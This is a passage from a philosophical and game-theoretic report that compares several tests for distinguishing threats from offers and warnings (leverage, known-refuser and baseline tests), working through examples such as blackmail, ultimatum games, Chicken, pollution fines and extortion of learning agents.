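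Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, describe threats in a similar way while testing a method for deflecting them. The threatener announces an act that would harm the target and that the threatener would "otherwise not be interested in". In their example, Alice says she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the advertisements would earn her less than $100, she is threatening him by their description. If they would win her $150 worth of Bob's customers, she is warning him about ordinary competition, because she has a reason to run them as long as he stays.

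Some writers on decision theory define extortion in bargaining terms, as doing something worse for yourself than your best alternative to an agreement, in order to influence the other party. Alice's best alternative is to walk away with nothing, and pressing the button would leave her $500 worse off than that.

### The leverage test

To apply this idea in a causal game, we remove the act's effect on the target's decision and check whether the sender still has a reason to act. The simplest way to do this is to fix the target's decision with a hard intervention, choosing the branch of the response rule in which the sender has to act. Alice has to press the button if Bob refuses and do the job if he pays. Her fire does not depend on what Bob does, so for the warning we can use the branch that is worse for her, in which he doesn't move his crop. The table shows what Alice and Bob each gain or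 lose, in dollars, in the chosen branch of each example.

| Case | Bob's decision | Alice if she acts | Alice if she doesn't | Bob if she acts | Bob if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat (press the button) | Refuses | −500 | 0 | −10,000 | 0 |
| Offer (do the job) | Complies | +500 | +1,000 | +1,000 | −1,000 |
| Warning (burn the field) | Refuses | +100 | 0 | −10,000 | 0 |

Pressing the button and doing the job each leave Alice $500 worse off than not acting, while burning the field leaves her $100 better off. So if her acts could not influence Bob, she would still burn the field but would not press the button or do the job.

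To state this generally, let $\pi_S$ be the sender's response rule and let $\pi_S^-$ be the same rule without the conditional act, so that "press only if Bob refuses" becomes "never press". Let $d$ be the decision by the target that requires the sender to act. The proposal passes the *leverage test* when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_S,\ d}[U_S] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_S^-,\ d}[U_S]$$

In words, with the target's decision fixed, acting is worth no more to the sender than not acting.

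The inequality resembles the one in Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, which also compares the sender's policy with an alternative while holding something fixed. Their definition holds outcomes at the values they take under the actual policy, whereas the leverage test fixes the target's decision at the one that requires the sender to act, even if the target would never make it. Both inequalities allow the two sides to be equal. If Alice lost nothing by pressing the button, she would have no reason to press it after a refusal, and most people would still say that she was threatening Bob. Schelling's wording is stricter because his threatener would prefer not to act.

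The leverage test separates the warning from the threat and the offer, but not the threat from the offer, because Alice would be $500 better off breaking her word in either case. The threat and the offer differ in Bob's columns, where pressing the button costs him $10,000 and doing the job is worth $2,000 to him. Schelling uses a related difference to distinguish threats from promises. A promise is a commitment to the other party, who can release the sender from it, but a threat would be useless if the target could do the same. Bob would gladly release Alice from any obligation to press the button after refusing to pay, but he would hold her to the job after paying. A definition of threats therefore needs a condition about harm as well as the leverage test.

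### Why the refusal branch matters

We can't test the threat by guaranteeing Bob's compliance, as we did in the influence test, and seeing whether Alice drops it. If Bob is certain to pay, she never has to press the button, so she has no reason to drop the threat. The guarantee does work for the offer, because Alice has to do the job when Bob pays. With payment certain, "do the job if he pays" is worth $500 to her and "never do the job" is worth $1,000.

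A small cost of speaking solved a similar problem for the influence test, but it doesn't help here. When Bob is certain to comply, Alice would rather save the dollar than spend it on either a threat or a warning. This shows that she speaks to influence him, but not why she would press the button or burn the field. To find that out, we have to look at what she would do if he refused.

Bob might also ignore Alice and refuse at random with probability $q$. On average, the threat then costs her $500q$ dollars, the offer costs her $500(1-q)$ dollars compared with keeping his money and doing nothing, and burning the field earns her $300 - 200q$ dollars, which is at least 100. Any $q$ strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same results as the table. If Bob is certain to comply ($q = 0$), the threat costs her nothing.

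### Harm that never happens

Schelling points out that the more certain a threatener is to carry out a threat, the less likely he is to have to do it. A successful promise, by contrast, has to be kept. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* explains that, in the ideal case, a threat therefore requires little of the threatener, unlike a promise. Alice pays $500 if Bob accepts her offer but nothing if he gives in to her threat.

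A definition based on intended harm would miss successful threats. By Theorem 7, an agent can intentionally cause only what its decision actually causes. If Bob pays, nobody destroys his $10,000, so Alice doesn't intentionally cause its destruction. She does intentionally cause him to send her $1,000, but she also does that when she makes him an offer.

Perhaps more surprisingly, she doesn't intend the destruction even when the threat fails. Suppose she thinks that Bob will pay in 90% of settings. Her threat is worth

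$$0.9 \times 1{,}000 - 0.1 \times 500 = 850$$

dollars, and silence is worth nothing. If Bob were guaranteed to pay in the settings where the threat works, silence would be worth $900, so that guarantee is enough to make her give up the threat. In the other settings, she presses the button and Bob loses his money, but guaranteeing that loss would not make silence any more attractive to her. By the definition of intention, his loss is a side effect of her policy, like the neighbour's car in the garage fire.

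The leverage test therefore has to apply to the response rule, not to what ends up happening. Alice chooses the rule even if she never has to press the button. If she is bluffing, we should test the rule she announces, as we did for the baseline test. White gives a reason to treat bluffs and sincere threats alike. In his example, Gray tells Black she will break his finger unless he gives her some information, and Black believes her and talks. Black's complaint seems to be the same whether or not Gray meant the threat, and it isn't mainly that she lied to him.

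### The combined definition

We can now combine the tests. A sender *threatens* a target if it makes a response rule known to the target and three conditions hold:

1. In at least one setting that the sender considers possible, it thereby intentionally causes the target to comply.
2. Once the target has refused, carrying out the act is worth no more to the sender than not carrying it out.
3. Refusing leaves the target worse off than it would be at the baseline.

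This report builds the definition from Ward and colleagues' account of intention, Schelling's account of threats and Nozick's baseline. None of them states it in this form. Oesterheld and colleagues come close with an informal description that includes both the harm and the threatener's lack of any other interest in the act.

The first condition mentions only one setting, to allow for threats that fail. Alice has threatened Bob if she thought he might give in, even if he turns out to be stubborn. She coerces him only in the settings where he gives in.

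Alice's threat meets all three conditions. Her offer fails the third. Her warning fails the second whatever baseline we choose, so we can now use an entitlement as the baseline without counting the warning as a threat.

The definition doesn't determine which threats are wrong. White gives the example of a basketball coach who makes her players run laps if they are late for practice. If she has no other reason to want the laps, she is threatening the players, but White sees nothing objectionable in it. He also mentions a customer who threatens to buy his car elsewhere unless the dealer includes an extended warranty. If the customer would get a better deal elsewhere, he is only giving a warning.

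### Other accounts that start from the sender

White avoids relying on a distinction between threats and offers. He thinks coercion is wrong because the coercer shifts responsibility for their own conduct onto the target. A mugger is responsible for making sure she doesn't shoot anybody. When she says she will shoot unless her victim hands over his wallet, she refuses that responsibility and leaves it to him to prevent the shooting. The coach doesn't do this, because she is free to set laps as a penalty.

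White's account also distinguishes a threat from a warning about what somebody else will do. Suppose you tell me that Ralph will punch me if I mention his nose. I have to take Ralph's likely misconduct into account, just as I would if he had threatened me himself, but you haven't refused any responsibility of your own. Under the combined definition, you aren't threatening me, because the punch isn't part of your response rule.

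The two approaches also agree about a pair of blackmail cases. Red knows that Gold is having an affair, and we can suppose that he would be permitted to tell her spouse. White thinks it is wrong for Red to demand money for his silence, but not objectionable in the same way for him to say that he will tell the spouse unless Gold confesses. By the leverage test, Red is threatening Gold in the first case if he would gain nothing by telling the spouse once she had refused to pay. In the second case, he may believe that the spouse ought to know, which gives him a reason to speak if Gold won't. White explains that the blackmailer decides whether to tell based on whether he is paid, when he ought to decide based on whether the harm to the marriage is justified.

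Another of White's examples, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, shows why the definition needs its first condition. Pedro will kill twenty villagers unless Jim kills one of them, but Pedro doesn't care whether Jim does it. Since Pedro isn't trying to influence Jim's decision, he isn't threatening Jim under this definition. White suggests that this indifference may explain why Pedro doesn't seem to wrong Jim in quite the same way as an ordinary coercer would.

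An account of coercion can focus on the sender without focusing on the sender's reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the coercer ultimately decides whether to coerce, so it may make more sense to identify coercion with something the coercer does than with its effect on the target. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* also starts from the coercer, but emphasises the power that coercers draw on. The leverage test leaves this out, since its result doesn't depend on how Alice came to control a button that can destroy Bob's savings, or on whether Bob could have got one too.

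One claimed advantage of focusing on the coercer's power is that we can explain coercion without first deciding what is morally required. The leverage test shares this advantage because it uses only the sender's payoffs. The combined definition loses it if the third condition uses a moralised baseline.

### Commitments made before the threat

According to Schelling, a threatener can commit himself by staking his reputation on carrying out the threat, signing a contract with a third party, or handing the matter to an agent who gets paid only for carrying it out. A driver can also commit himself by going too fast to stop, which leaves the other driver with the last chance to avoid a crash.

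Such commitments create a problem for the leverage test because they change the sender's payoffs. Suppose that before Alice speaks to Bob, she signs a contract to pay somebody $600 if Bob refuses and she doesn't press the button. After a refusal, pressing costs her $500 and not pressing costs her $600. She now has a reason to press, so if we start the model after she signs, the test classes her announcement as a warning. Schelling also says that when the commitment comes first, it changes the threatener's true incentives, so telling the target about it is in effect a warning.

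We can deal with this by starting the model earlier and applying the test to the contract. Alice would not have signed it if it couldn't influence Bob, since it could only cost her money. So the test should use the payoffs she would have had without any commitment she made to influence him. The same applies to another of Schelling's examples, in which someone deliberately gives sadists the authority to punish. The sadists have their own reason to punish, but whoever appointed them did so to frighten potential offenders.

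The test needs a further change to handle threats that protect a reputation. Suppose Alice has many victims, and pressing Bob's button would earn her an extra $2,000 by frightening the others into paying. Pressing it after he refuses is then worth $1,500 to her, even if nothing could change his mind. But the $2,000 comes entirely from her influence over other people's decisions, so the test should remove the act's effect on the decisions of anyone else she might threaten, and on Bob's later decisions. Schelling describes how a threatener can use such effects by dividing a large threat into several small ones. The first few are easier to carry out because they serve as a lesson, and carrying them out makes the rest believable.

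An observer may be able to tell a threat from a warning by what happens after the target refuses. Schelling notes that when a threat has failed, both sides would like to undo the commitment, because carrying out the threat no longer serves any purpose. Alice might welcome an excuse not to press the button, but she would not look for an excuse not to burn her field.

Sometimes the sender has not compared the payoffs. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling recalls Churchill's statement that the British would fight on the beaches. Nobody supposed that Churchill had calculated whether this was the right policy, since people expect soldiers to defend their homeland even when it is futile. Declaring war on Germany over Poland, by contrast, was a policy decision. The leverage test is easier to apply to decisions of that kind, because we can at least ask what the government expected to gain.

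### The employer and his accounts

The employer is the best case for this view. Suppose his factory earns $100,000 a year without a union. If a union would turn this into a loss of $20,000, closing the factory saves him $20,000 a year, and he is warning the workers. If the factory would still earn $40,000 with a union, closing it costs him $40,000 a year, and he is threatening them. In both cases, the workers would lose their jobs and he hopes to influence their vote. We can also use his accounts to determine whether he would have closed the factory anyway, which the predicted baseline left open.

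But the workers may not be able to see his accounts. Schelling points out that even a person giving a true warning may find it hard to prove that he would have a reason to act. An employer whose factory would stay profitable can also gain by claiming that it wouldn't. If the workers believe him, they will expect him to close it even without proof that he is committed to doing so, and he can pass off a threat as a warning.

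A threatener's reasons may also depend on circumstances that nobody can predict. Suppose a factory with a union would lose $20,000 in a recession and earn $40,000 in any other year. An employer who cares only about money would close it in a recession and otherwise keep it open. If he says he will close it whatever happens, he is giving a warning about recessions and making a threat about all other years. Averaging the results across recessions and other years could hide this difference, so we should apply the leverage test separately to each setting in which he would know his profits before deciding.

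### The sadist

The view is harder to defend when the threatener would enjoy carrying out the threat. Suppose destroying Bob's money gives Alice pleasure that she values at $700. Pressing the button is then worth $200 to her after the cost, and she would press it even if doing so couldn't influence Bob. When she tells him to pay $1,000 or lose his savings, she fails the leverage test, so by the combined definition she isn't threatening him. If he pays and she doesn't press the button, she gives up that $200. Relative to the predicted baseline, she is offering to spare his money for a fee.

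Most people would call this a threat, and would think worse of the sadist than of the original Alice. Someone could still accept the result, as Stevens accepted that the slave owner was making an offer. If the sadist was going to press the button anyway, Bob is $9,000 better off for having the chance to pay. The wrong lies in her willingness to destroy his money, which would be wrong even if she demanded nothing. White could not accept the result so easily, because the sadist is responsible for leaving Bob's money alone, however much she would enjoy destroying it, and she shifts that responsibility to Bob.

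Another reply is to exclude malice from the sender's payoffs by asking whether she would carry out the act if the target didn't mind it. The extortionist wouldn't, because the threat would no longer work. The sadist wouldn't either, if what she enjoys is Bob's distress. The neighbour would still burn her field. In the causal graph, we would remove any gain that Alice gets from Bob's loss before applying the leverage test. Pressing the button is then worth −$500 to the sadist, so her proposal counts as a threat under the definition.

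This change would also cover revenge. Schelling remarks that a threatener can pretend to want revenge badly enough to harm himself for it, and that this is probably easiest for people who really are vengeful. Under the original leverage test, Alice's vengefulness would make her statement a warning rather than a threat. But the change would also mean that a judge who punishes offenders only because he thinks they deserve to suffer is threatening them when he tells them the penalty. That may be acceptable, since people do speak of the threat of punishment.

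### Mixed motives

A threatener without malice may still have another reason to carry out the act. Suppose a rival of Bob's will pay Alice $300 if she destroys his savings. Pressing the button would still cost her $200 overall, so she would do it only to influence Bob, and her demand is a threat. If the rival pays $600, pressing earns her $100, and her demand is no longer a threat by this definition. The classification changes at $500, so one dollar more from the rival can change whether the demand is a threat, even though Bob faces the same choice.

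The leverage test also does not count influence as a reason when another reason would have been enough. With the rival paying $600, Alice might still be thinking only of the $2,000 she could get by frightening her other victims. She would press the button even without it, so she fails the test. The definition of intention gave the same kind of result for Suzy when she knew that Billy would have shattered the bottle anyway.

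A more serious objection is that when the rival pays $600, Alice has the same independent reason to press the button as she has to burn her field in the warning. Each act is worth $100 to her and costs Bob $10,000. Suppose in each case she asks Bob for $1,000 not to go ahead. Her neighbours might think it reasonable for her to accept money for leaving her own field unburned, but they would call it extortion if she made Bob outbid somebody who had hired her to destroy his savings. Excluding malice doesn't distinguish the cases, because she has nothing against Bob in either.

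The obvious difference is that Alice may burn her own field but has no right to destroy Bob's money. Changing the baseline in the third condition doesn't help, because both demands fail the second condition. To class the hired vandal's demand as a threat, we would have to ignore any reason she has for doing something she has no right to do. This would bring the definition closer to White's account, but the leverage test would then require more than the sender's payoffs.

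### Starting a fire to sell water

A man who starts a fire to sell water creates a different problem, because the harm has already begun when he makes his proposal. Suppose he spends $10 to set a fire that will destroy Bob's crop, worth $10,000. He then offers to put the fire out for $1,000, using water that costs him $50. If the model begins after the fire has started, his proposal counts as an ordinary offer, because Bob will lose his crop without help and the man has a reason not to give his water away.

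If the model begins before the fire, we can treat starting the fire and selling the water as a single policy. If Bob refuses to buy, this policy costs the man $10, whereas leaving the crop alone would have cost him nothing. He therefore had no reason to start the fire except to influence Bob's decision. Refusing also leaves Bob $10,000 worse off than if the man had done neither, so the proposal meets all three conditions. The same analysis applies to Zimmerman's employer, who stops people from building boats so that they will work for him.

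By contrast, the passer-by who charges a drowning swimmer for a rescue did nothing to put the swimmer in the water, however early the model begins. If the swimmer refuses to pay, the passer-by also has a reason to leave that has nothing to do with influence, because leaving saves him the effort of a rescue. He therefore isn't threatening anyone under the combined definition, even if the swimmer is entitled to be rescued.

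Including the fire in the model gives a plausible result, but it stretches the meaning of "threat". The man never says he will harm Bob, and Bob may think the fire was an accident. The definition of deception may not cover this case either. If Bob would buy the water whether he thought the fire was an accident or arson, then by the behavioural test he has no belief about how it started, and therefore no false belief.

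### When the target refuses in advance

Another problem with the combined definition is that it counts Bob's best defence as a threat against Alice. Suppose he announces, before Alice has said anything, that he will never pay an extortionist. If she threatens him anyway, keeping his word costs him $9,000. His only reason to refuse at that point is the effect his policy was meant to have on her choice, so he passes the leverage test. He made the announcement to keep her from threatening him. If she goes ahead, he refuses and she presses the button, which leaves her $500 worse off than if they had both said nothing. All three conditions therefore hold.

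Bob only keeps his money, but withholding something can be a threat too, as when a parent threatens to stop a child's pocket money. To say that Alice brings the $500 loss on herself, we would need some way to decide that Bob may withhold $1,000 from her without threatening her. Their reasons alone don't tell us which of them is the extortionist, since each has adopted a rule that would be costly to carry out in order to influence the other.

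## The view that a threat is a demand one does better to be known to refuse

A third view defines a threat as a demand that the target does better to be known to refuse. Bob could save $1,000 by announcing that he will never pay an extortionist, because Alice has no reason to threaten someone she knows won't pay. If he announced that he would never pay a builder, he would only lose the chance of getting some work done.

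A commenter on Paul Christiano's 2018 post *Implicit extortion* proposed this view. The commenter wrote that you are worse off if other people expect you to pay extortionists but better off if they expect you to pay trading partners, and suggested that this difference could define extortion. The commenter granted that there might be better definitions and that the boundary is a bit blurry.

Christiano's post is about artificial agents that learn from rewards. Suppose someone asks such an agent for $100 every day and attacks it whenever it doesn't pay. He doesn't have to explain the connection, because the agent will learn from experience that refusing leads to an attack. If each attack costs the agent $150, it does better to pay on any given day. The attacker can still profit even if each attack costs him $500. If the agent refuses one time in ten to see what happens, then over ten days he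 collects $900 and spends $500 on one attack, which leaves him $400 ahead. Paying is usually the best response to an extortionist who is already committed, but a policy of paying is a mistake, because he would have left the agent alone if he had known that it would never pay.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* makes a similar point about third parties. If you give in to one extortionist, others have a reason to extort you too, whereas a successful bargain makes other people more likely to trade with you.

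### The known-refuser test

To apply this idea in a causal game, we have the sender predict the target's policy before choosing its own. Let $\beta_S(\pi_T)$ be the policy that the sender would choose if it expected the target to follow $\pi_T$. A proposal passes the *known-refuser test* when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta_S(\text{refuse}),\ \text{refuse}}[U_T] \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{\beta_S(\text{comply}),\ \text{comply}}[U_T]$$

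The target is better off when the sender correctly expects it to refuse than when the sender correctly expects it to comply.

This inequality lets the other agent respond to the change of policy, unlike the one in the definition of intention. The firm responded in this way in Hammond and colleagues' job market when it knew about the lottery.

If Alice expects Bob to refuse, she expects a threat to cost her $500, so she doesn't threaten him and he keeps his money. If she expects him to turn down the job, there is no deal. If she expects him to leave his crop where it is, she burns her field anyway. The table shows Bob's gains and losses in dollars.

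| Case | Alice expects Bob to refuse | Alice expects Bob to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 | −1,000 |
| Offer | 0 | +1,000 |
| Warning | −10,000 | −1,000 |

Only the threat passes the test, because it is the only one of the three games in which Bob would prefer the equilibrium where he refuses. Subgame perfection excludes that equilibrium in all three games. Each column gives Bob's payoffs in a Nash equilibrium of the game.

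The test's main attraction is that it needs neither a moral baseline nor access to the sender's motives. Suppose your neighbour plays loud music that bothers you as much as losing $30 would, and he wants $10 to turn it down. He may like loud music, or he may play it only so that people will pay him to stop. Once the music is on, your choice is the same in either case. But if he had known you would never pay, the neighbour who likes loud music would have played it anyway, and you would be $30 worse off instead of $10. The neighbour who plays it only for the money would not have played it, and you would have lost nothing, so only his demand counts as a threat under the test.

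To reach this result, we only need to know how the neighbour treats people who never pay, which we may be able to learn from his past behaviour. We don't have to decide whether people have a right to play loud music or find out what the neighbour enjoys. For an artificial agent, the policy oracle in Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition would give us the same information. The sender doesn't have to say anything either, which will matter for threats between agents who cannot communicate. In a single encounter with a stranger, though, we would have to infer from his payoffs what he would have done, which requires much the same information as the leverage test.

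The known-refuser test would also give people who follow the advice never to give in to blackmail a way to tell blackmail from trade. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* points out that the advice relies mostly on our intuitions for this. However, if we define a threat as a demand that you do better to be known to refuse, the benefit of being known to refuse threats is true by definition and no longer a discovery about them.

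### Low offers

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10, and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose the proposer offers $2 to a responder he expects to accept it. If he had known that she would refuse anything less than $5, he would have offered her $5. She does better to be known to refuse low offers, so the $2 offer is extortion by this definition.

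It would fail the baseline test, at least on the predicted baseline, because refusing leaves her with nothing, which is what she had before.

By the same reasoning, an even split of $5 each is extortion too. If offers have to be in whole dollars, a responder known to refuse anything less than $9 gets $9, since the proposer would rather keep $1 than nothing.

Alice's offer has the same problem. In the table, Bob could only pay $1,000 or go without. Suppose instead that Alice can choose her price and knows that he will refuse anything above $600. She would still do the job for $600, since it costs her $500, and Bob would gain $1,400 instead of $1,000. So her offer counts as a threat if "refusing" means refusing her price, but not if it means refusing to deal with her. This test therefore requires us to choose a reference policy for the target, as the baseline test did for the sender.

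Armstrong (2013), in *Duller blackmail definitions*, ran into this difficulty when he looked for a meaningful difference between blackmailing someone with compromising letters and selling a collector something they badly want. A commenter, Oscar Cunningham, suggested that your commitment is blackmail if it makes me wish I had already committed to refusing and had let you know. Armstrong replied that this was the problem, because the definition covered every example he had come up with.

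Cunningham then decided that both cases are about dividing the gains from a deal. If the seller values the item at £9 and the collector values it at £1,000, a sale creates £991 for them to share. If the letters would embarrass both people, destroying them creates a gain equal to what secrecy is worth to the two of them together. He thought the letters differ in having a natural division, in which the holder destroys them and asks for nothing, and that a blackmailer wants more than this. Another commenter, wedrifid, was about two-thirds serious in concluding that "extortion" is our name for an ultimatum we have decided to reject.

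If they are right, the test correctly counts the low offer as a threat. Armstrong wanted a definition for designing decision theories that resist blackmail but can still negotiate. For that purpose, low offers and threats are alike, since an agent that accepts every low offer will keep receiving them. But as a test of which proposals are coercive, it seems to get this case wrong. The responder is $2 better off than if the proposer had never come along, and most people would call the proposer mean, not threatening. An automatic check that used the test would flag much ordinary haggling.

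This view could also classify both sides' terms in the same deal as threats. Armstrong imagines the owner of a bauble that can save a civilisation, who has committed to rejecting any price below 99.9% of what the civilisation is worth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and decision theory, answered that a buyer could just as well commit to paying no more than 10%, and that a seller who considers only the consequences of the current sale would then accept. Each side would do better to be known to refuse the other's terms. Yudkowsky suggests that a rational agent might refuse to go beyond a fair division in either direction, but says that nobody has worked out in general what a fair division is.

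### Household chores and walking away

Suppose two flatmates, Carol and Dave, each value a clean flat at 6. Doing all the chores costs 4, and doing half of them costs 2. Carol has always done all the chores, which leaves her with 2 and Dave with 6. She then says that she will stop unless he does his share. If he gives in, they each get 4. If she had expected him to refuse no matter what she said, she would have kept cleaning, because a dirty flat is worth nothing to her. Dave would have kept his 6, so by the known-refuser test she is extorting him.

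A defender of the test can reply that Carol might not have gone on doing Dave's share. If she had been sure that he would never help, she might have moved out, or decided that she would rather live in a mess than be treated unfairly. Dave could then get at most 2, by doing all the cleaning himself, and her ultimatum would fail the test. But then her ultimatum counts as extortion only if she is patient enough to have gone on doing his share, which seems backwards.

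The test does better with ordinary walking away. A trader asks $8 for a pair of shoes that cost him $4, and a customer says she will leave unless he accepts $5. If the shoes are worth $7 to her, she really would leave rather than pay $8. A trader known to refuse would earn nothing, compared with $1 if he accepted, so her proposal isn't a threat. If the shoes are worth $10 to her, she would pay $8 to a trader she expected to hold firm. He would earn $4 instead of $1, so by this test her proposal is a threat.

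The leverage test gives the same results, because only the first customer has a reason to leave apart from its effect on the trader. It still seems a stretch to say the second customer is extorting him, since she has no obligation to buy from him.

### Refusing only some of the time

If we use the test as advice as well as a definition, an agent that follows it always refuses unfair demands, and loses everything at stake whenever somebody makes one anyway. Some writers on decision theory therefore recommend giving in with a probability just low enough that whoever makes the demand doesn't benefit from it.

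Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If only one of them swerves, the one who swerves loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, they get nothing, and if neither does, they each lose 100. The fair solution, let us say, is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth an average of 2 to each driver. Now suppose one driver commits himself to going straight, and the other responds by swerving 97% of the time. The committed driver gets

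$$0.97 \times 5 - 0.03 \times 100 = 1.85$$

This is less than the 2 he would have got from the coin toss, so he has no reason to make the commitment, even though the other driver nearly always gives in. She loses 3.97 on average, compared with 100 if she never swerved.

The same method works in the ultimatum game. A responder who is offered $2 can accept with probability slightly below 5/8. The proposer keeps $8 when she accepts, so he averages slightly less than the $5 he would have got from a fair offer. She averages about $1.25, whereas she would get nothing by always refusing.

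For Alice's threat, the fair outcome is presumably that no money changes hands, so Bob has to keep her average gain below zero. If he pays with probability $p$, she gets

$$1{,}000p - 500(1 - p)$$

dollars, which is negative when $p$ is below one in three. If she threatens him anyway, he loses about $7,000 on average instead of $10,000. He has to refuse far more often than the driver in Chicken because a failed threat costs Alice only half of what a successful one would earn her, whereas a crash costs the committed driver twenty times what he stands to gain.

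Random refusal makes resisting low offers less wasteful, but it again requires a baseline, because somebody has to decide that 2, $5 and zero are the fair outcomes in these games. People may disagree about that in good faith. If the proposer offers an even split but the responder thinks she deserves $6, she will accept slightly less than four times in five, and otherwise they will lose the whole $10. If she revises her idea of fairness each time, a stubborn proposer can exploit her again, but if she never does, she will keep losing deals with people who honestly disagree with her.

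The target also has to know what the sender stands to gain and lose. A target who knows nothing about this is advised not to give in at all.

### When the sender predicts badly or not at all

Suppose Alice threatens Bob only if she predicts that he will pay, and her prediction is right with probability $a$ whatever his policy is. If his policy is to refuse, she threatens him by mistake with probability $1 - a$, and he loses $10{,}000(1 - a)$ dollars on average. If his policy is to pay, she threatens him with probability $a$, and he loses $1{,}000a$ dollars. Refusing is the better policy only when

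$$a > \tfrac{10}{11}$$

If Alice correctly predicts whether Bob will pay nine times in ten, Bob expects to lose $1,000 by refusing and $900 by paying. Her demand would then fail the test for a threat, and she would not count as an extortionist, although she is making the same demand and means it just as much.

We can avoid this by assuming that the sender knows the target's policy for certain, as in the table. Alice's demand then counts as a threat no matter how badly she actually predicts Bob's policy. But the definition no longer matches the advice to refuse threats, because Bob may do better to pay the real Alice.

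A target can try to become more predictable by building a record of refusals. *Implicit extortion* argues that an agent trained by simple reinforcement learning could not learn to do this. The agent adjusts its policy before the bad effects of looking like someone who pays appear, so it never connects its payments with the demands they attract.

Suppose Alice has committed in advance to threatening everyone she meets, whatever she expects them to do. Bob then loses $10,000 if he is known to refuse and $1,000 if he is known to pay. These are the same losses as in the warning, so her demand isn't a threat by this test. One critic in the discussion of *Implicit extortion* said that we could describe rain as a threat to soak anyone who doesn't carry an umbrella. Whether it rains doesn't depend on how people would respond, which distinguishes rain from a threat that depends on the sender's prediction,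 but not from Alice's.

We can start the model earlier, as we did with Alice's contract, and consider whether she would have committed herself if she had expected people to refuse. This works if she committed herself in order to get money from people like Bob. If she threatens people out of habit and has never considered whether they will pay, there is no earlier decision to examine.

Starting earlier also makes it matter who predicts whom. So far, Alice has predicted Bob's policy. Suppose instead that Bob predicts hers before he decides whether to announce that he will never pay. If he expects her to threaten him regardless, he does better to pay, and she gets $1,000. If he expects his announcement to deter her, he makes it, and she gets nothing. Alice therefore does better if she is known to ignore the announcement, so Bob is threatening her by the known-refuser test. The combined definition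 gave the same unwelcome result.

Similarly, a woman might be ready to kick and scream if somebody tried to snatch her purse. A thief would do better if she knew that nothing would stop him, because she might then let go without a fight, so the test counts her readiness to resist as a threat to him. It also counts a child's habit of throwing a tantrum in every shop until his parent buys him a toy, since the parent would do better to be known never to give in. Most people would accuse only the child of extortion, because he threatens trouble to get something he has no right to, while the woman threatens it to keep what is hers. Separating the cases this way requires knowing what each person is entitled to, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

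## Cases on which the definitions disagree

Alice's threat to Bob passes all four tests, while her offer and her warning each fail at least one. The five proposals below are harder to classify. In each, the sender can only make the proposal or stay silent, and we measure gains and losses relative to what each side had before the sender spoke. We apply the baseline test twice to each case, once using the predicted baseline and once using what the target is entitled to.

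### Blackmail

Red, White's blackmailer, asks Gold for $1,000 to keep her affair secret. Exposure would be as bad for her as losing $10,000, and publishing would cost Red $50. Suppose he is free to publish.

Red intentionally causes Gold to pay, because without making the demand he would get nothing unless she were going to pay him anyway. Refusing leaves her $10,000 below the predicted baseline. His demand passes the leverage test because, once she has refused, publishing costs him $50 and brings him nothing. It also passes the known-refuser test, because he would have left her alone if he had expected her to refuse. But if he is free to publish, she has no right to his silence, so refusing doesn't leave her worse off than she is entitled to be.

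The economist Walter Block, quoted in the discussion of *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, points out that blackmail consists of two acts that are each legal separately, threatening to tell a secret and asking for money. Lawyers and philosophers discuss this as the paradox of blackmail. White takes such cases to refute the principle that a threat is wrong exactly when the threatened act would be wrong. He still accepts that if the act would be wrong, there is a moral presumption against threatening it.

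Now suppose a newspaper would pay Red $300 for the story, so that publishing earns him $250 after his costs. He would have sold the story if he had never thought of approaching Gold, and he would sell it if he knew she would refuse. His demand therefore fails every test except the influence test, although Gold faces the same choice as before. The result was similar when a rival paid Alice to destroy Bob's savings, but we could say that Alice had no right to destroy them, whereas Red is free to sell his story.

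### Fines for polluters

A factory pollutes a river. Cleaning its waste would cost it $100,000 a year and would be worth $200,000 a year to the people downstream. The state, acting for those people, announces a new fine of $150,000 a year for polluting. Collecting the fine would cost $20,000 in legal fees. We assume for now that the state puts no value on the revenue.

The announcement is worth $200,000 to the state if the factory cleans its waste, and silence would be worth the same if the factory were going to clean it anyway, so the state intentionally causes the factory's decision to clean. Refusing leaves the factory $150,000 worse off than it would have been without the law. If the factory keeps polluting, the state gains nothing from the fine and pays the legal fees, so the law meets the leverage test. It also meets the known-refuser test, because the state would have saved the fees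 if it had known that the factory would pollute whatever the penalty. It fails only on the entitlement baseline, because the factory has no right to pollute the river for free.

These are the same results as for blackmail, so no combination of the four tests can allow the fine and prohibit Red's demand.

If the state does value the revenue, collecting the fine earns it $130,000. It would then collect the fine even if this could not influence anyone, so the announcement counts as a warning under the leverage test. This is odd, because the same announcement would be a threat if the government lost money on its fines. We can fix this as we did for the sadist, by leaving out whatever the state gains from the factory's loss, which makes the law a threat again.

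The known-refuser test gives a different result if other factories are watching. The state would then fine even a factory it expected to break the law, to deter the others. Being known to refuse would cost that factory $150,000 instead of $100,000, so the law is no longer a threat by this test. It is still a threat by the leverage test, which doesn't count the effect of the punishment on other people's decisions.

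### Help on degrading terms

In an example from Joel Feinberg that White discusses, a child needs an operation that her mother can't afford. A millionaire offers to pay for it if the mother has sex with him. Suppose the operation is worth 100 to the mother and having sex with him is worth -60 to her, while her compliance is worth 30 to him and the operation costs him 10. If she accepts, she gains 40 and he gains 20. If she refuses, neither gains anything.

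The millionaire would rather have the woman's compliance without paying for the operation, so he intentionally causes her decision. Once she has complied, he would be 10 better off breaking his word, so the proposal passes the leverage test. But refusing leaves her where she was, and she is no worse off than she is entitled to be unless he owes her the operation. She would also lose 40 if she were known to refuse. The tests gave the same results for Alice's offer to do a job for Bob, so they don't distinguish that offer from the millionaire's proposal.

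Stevens would not expect them to, because he thinks some offers are coercive. He considers three claims that can't all be true: coercion requires a threat, some offers are coercive, and no proposal is both a threat and an offer. He defends the last two and rejects the first. The third claim follows from his criteria, by which an offer improves one of the target's options and a threat worsens one. Offers also seem to add to the options the target believes it has, while threats reduce them.

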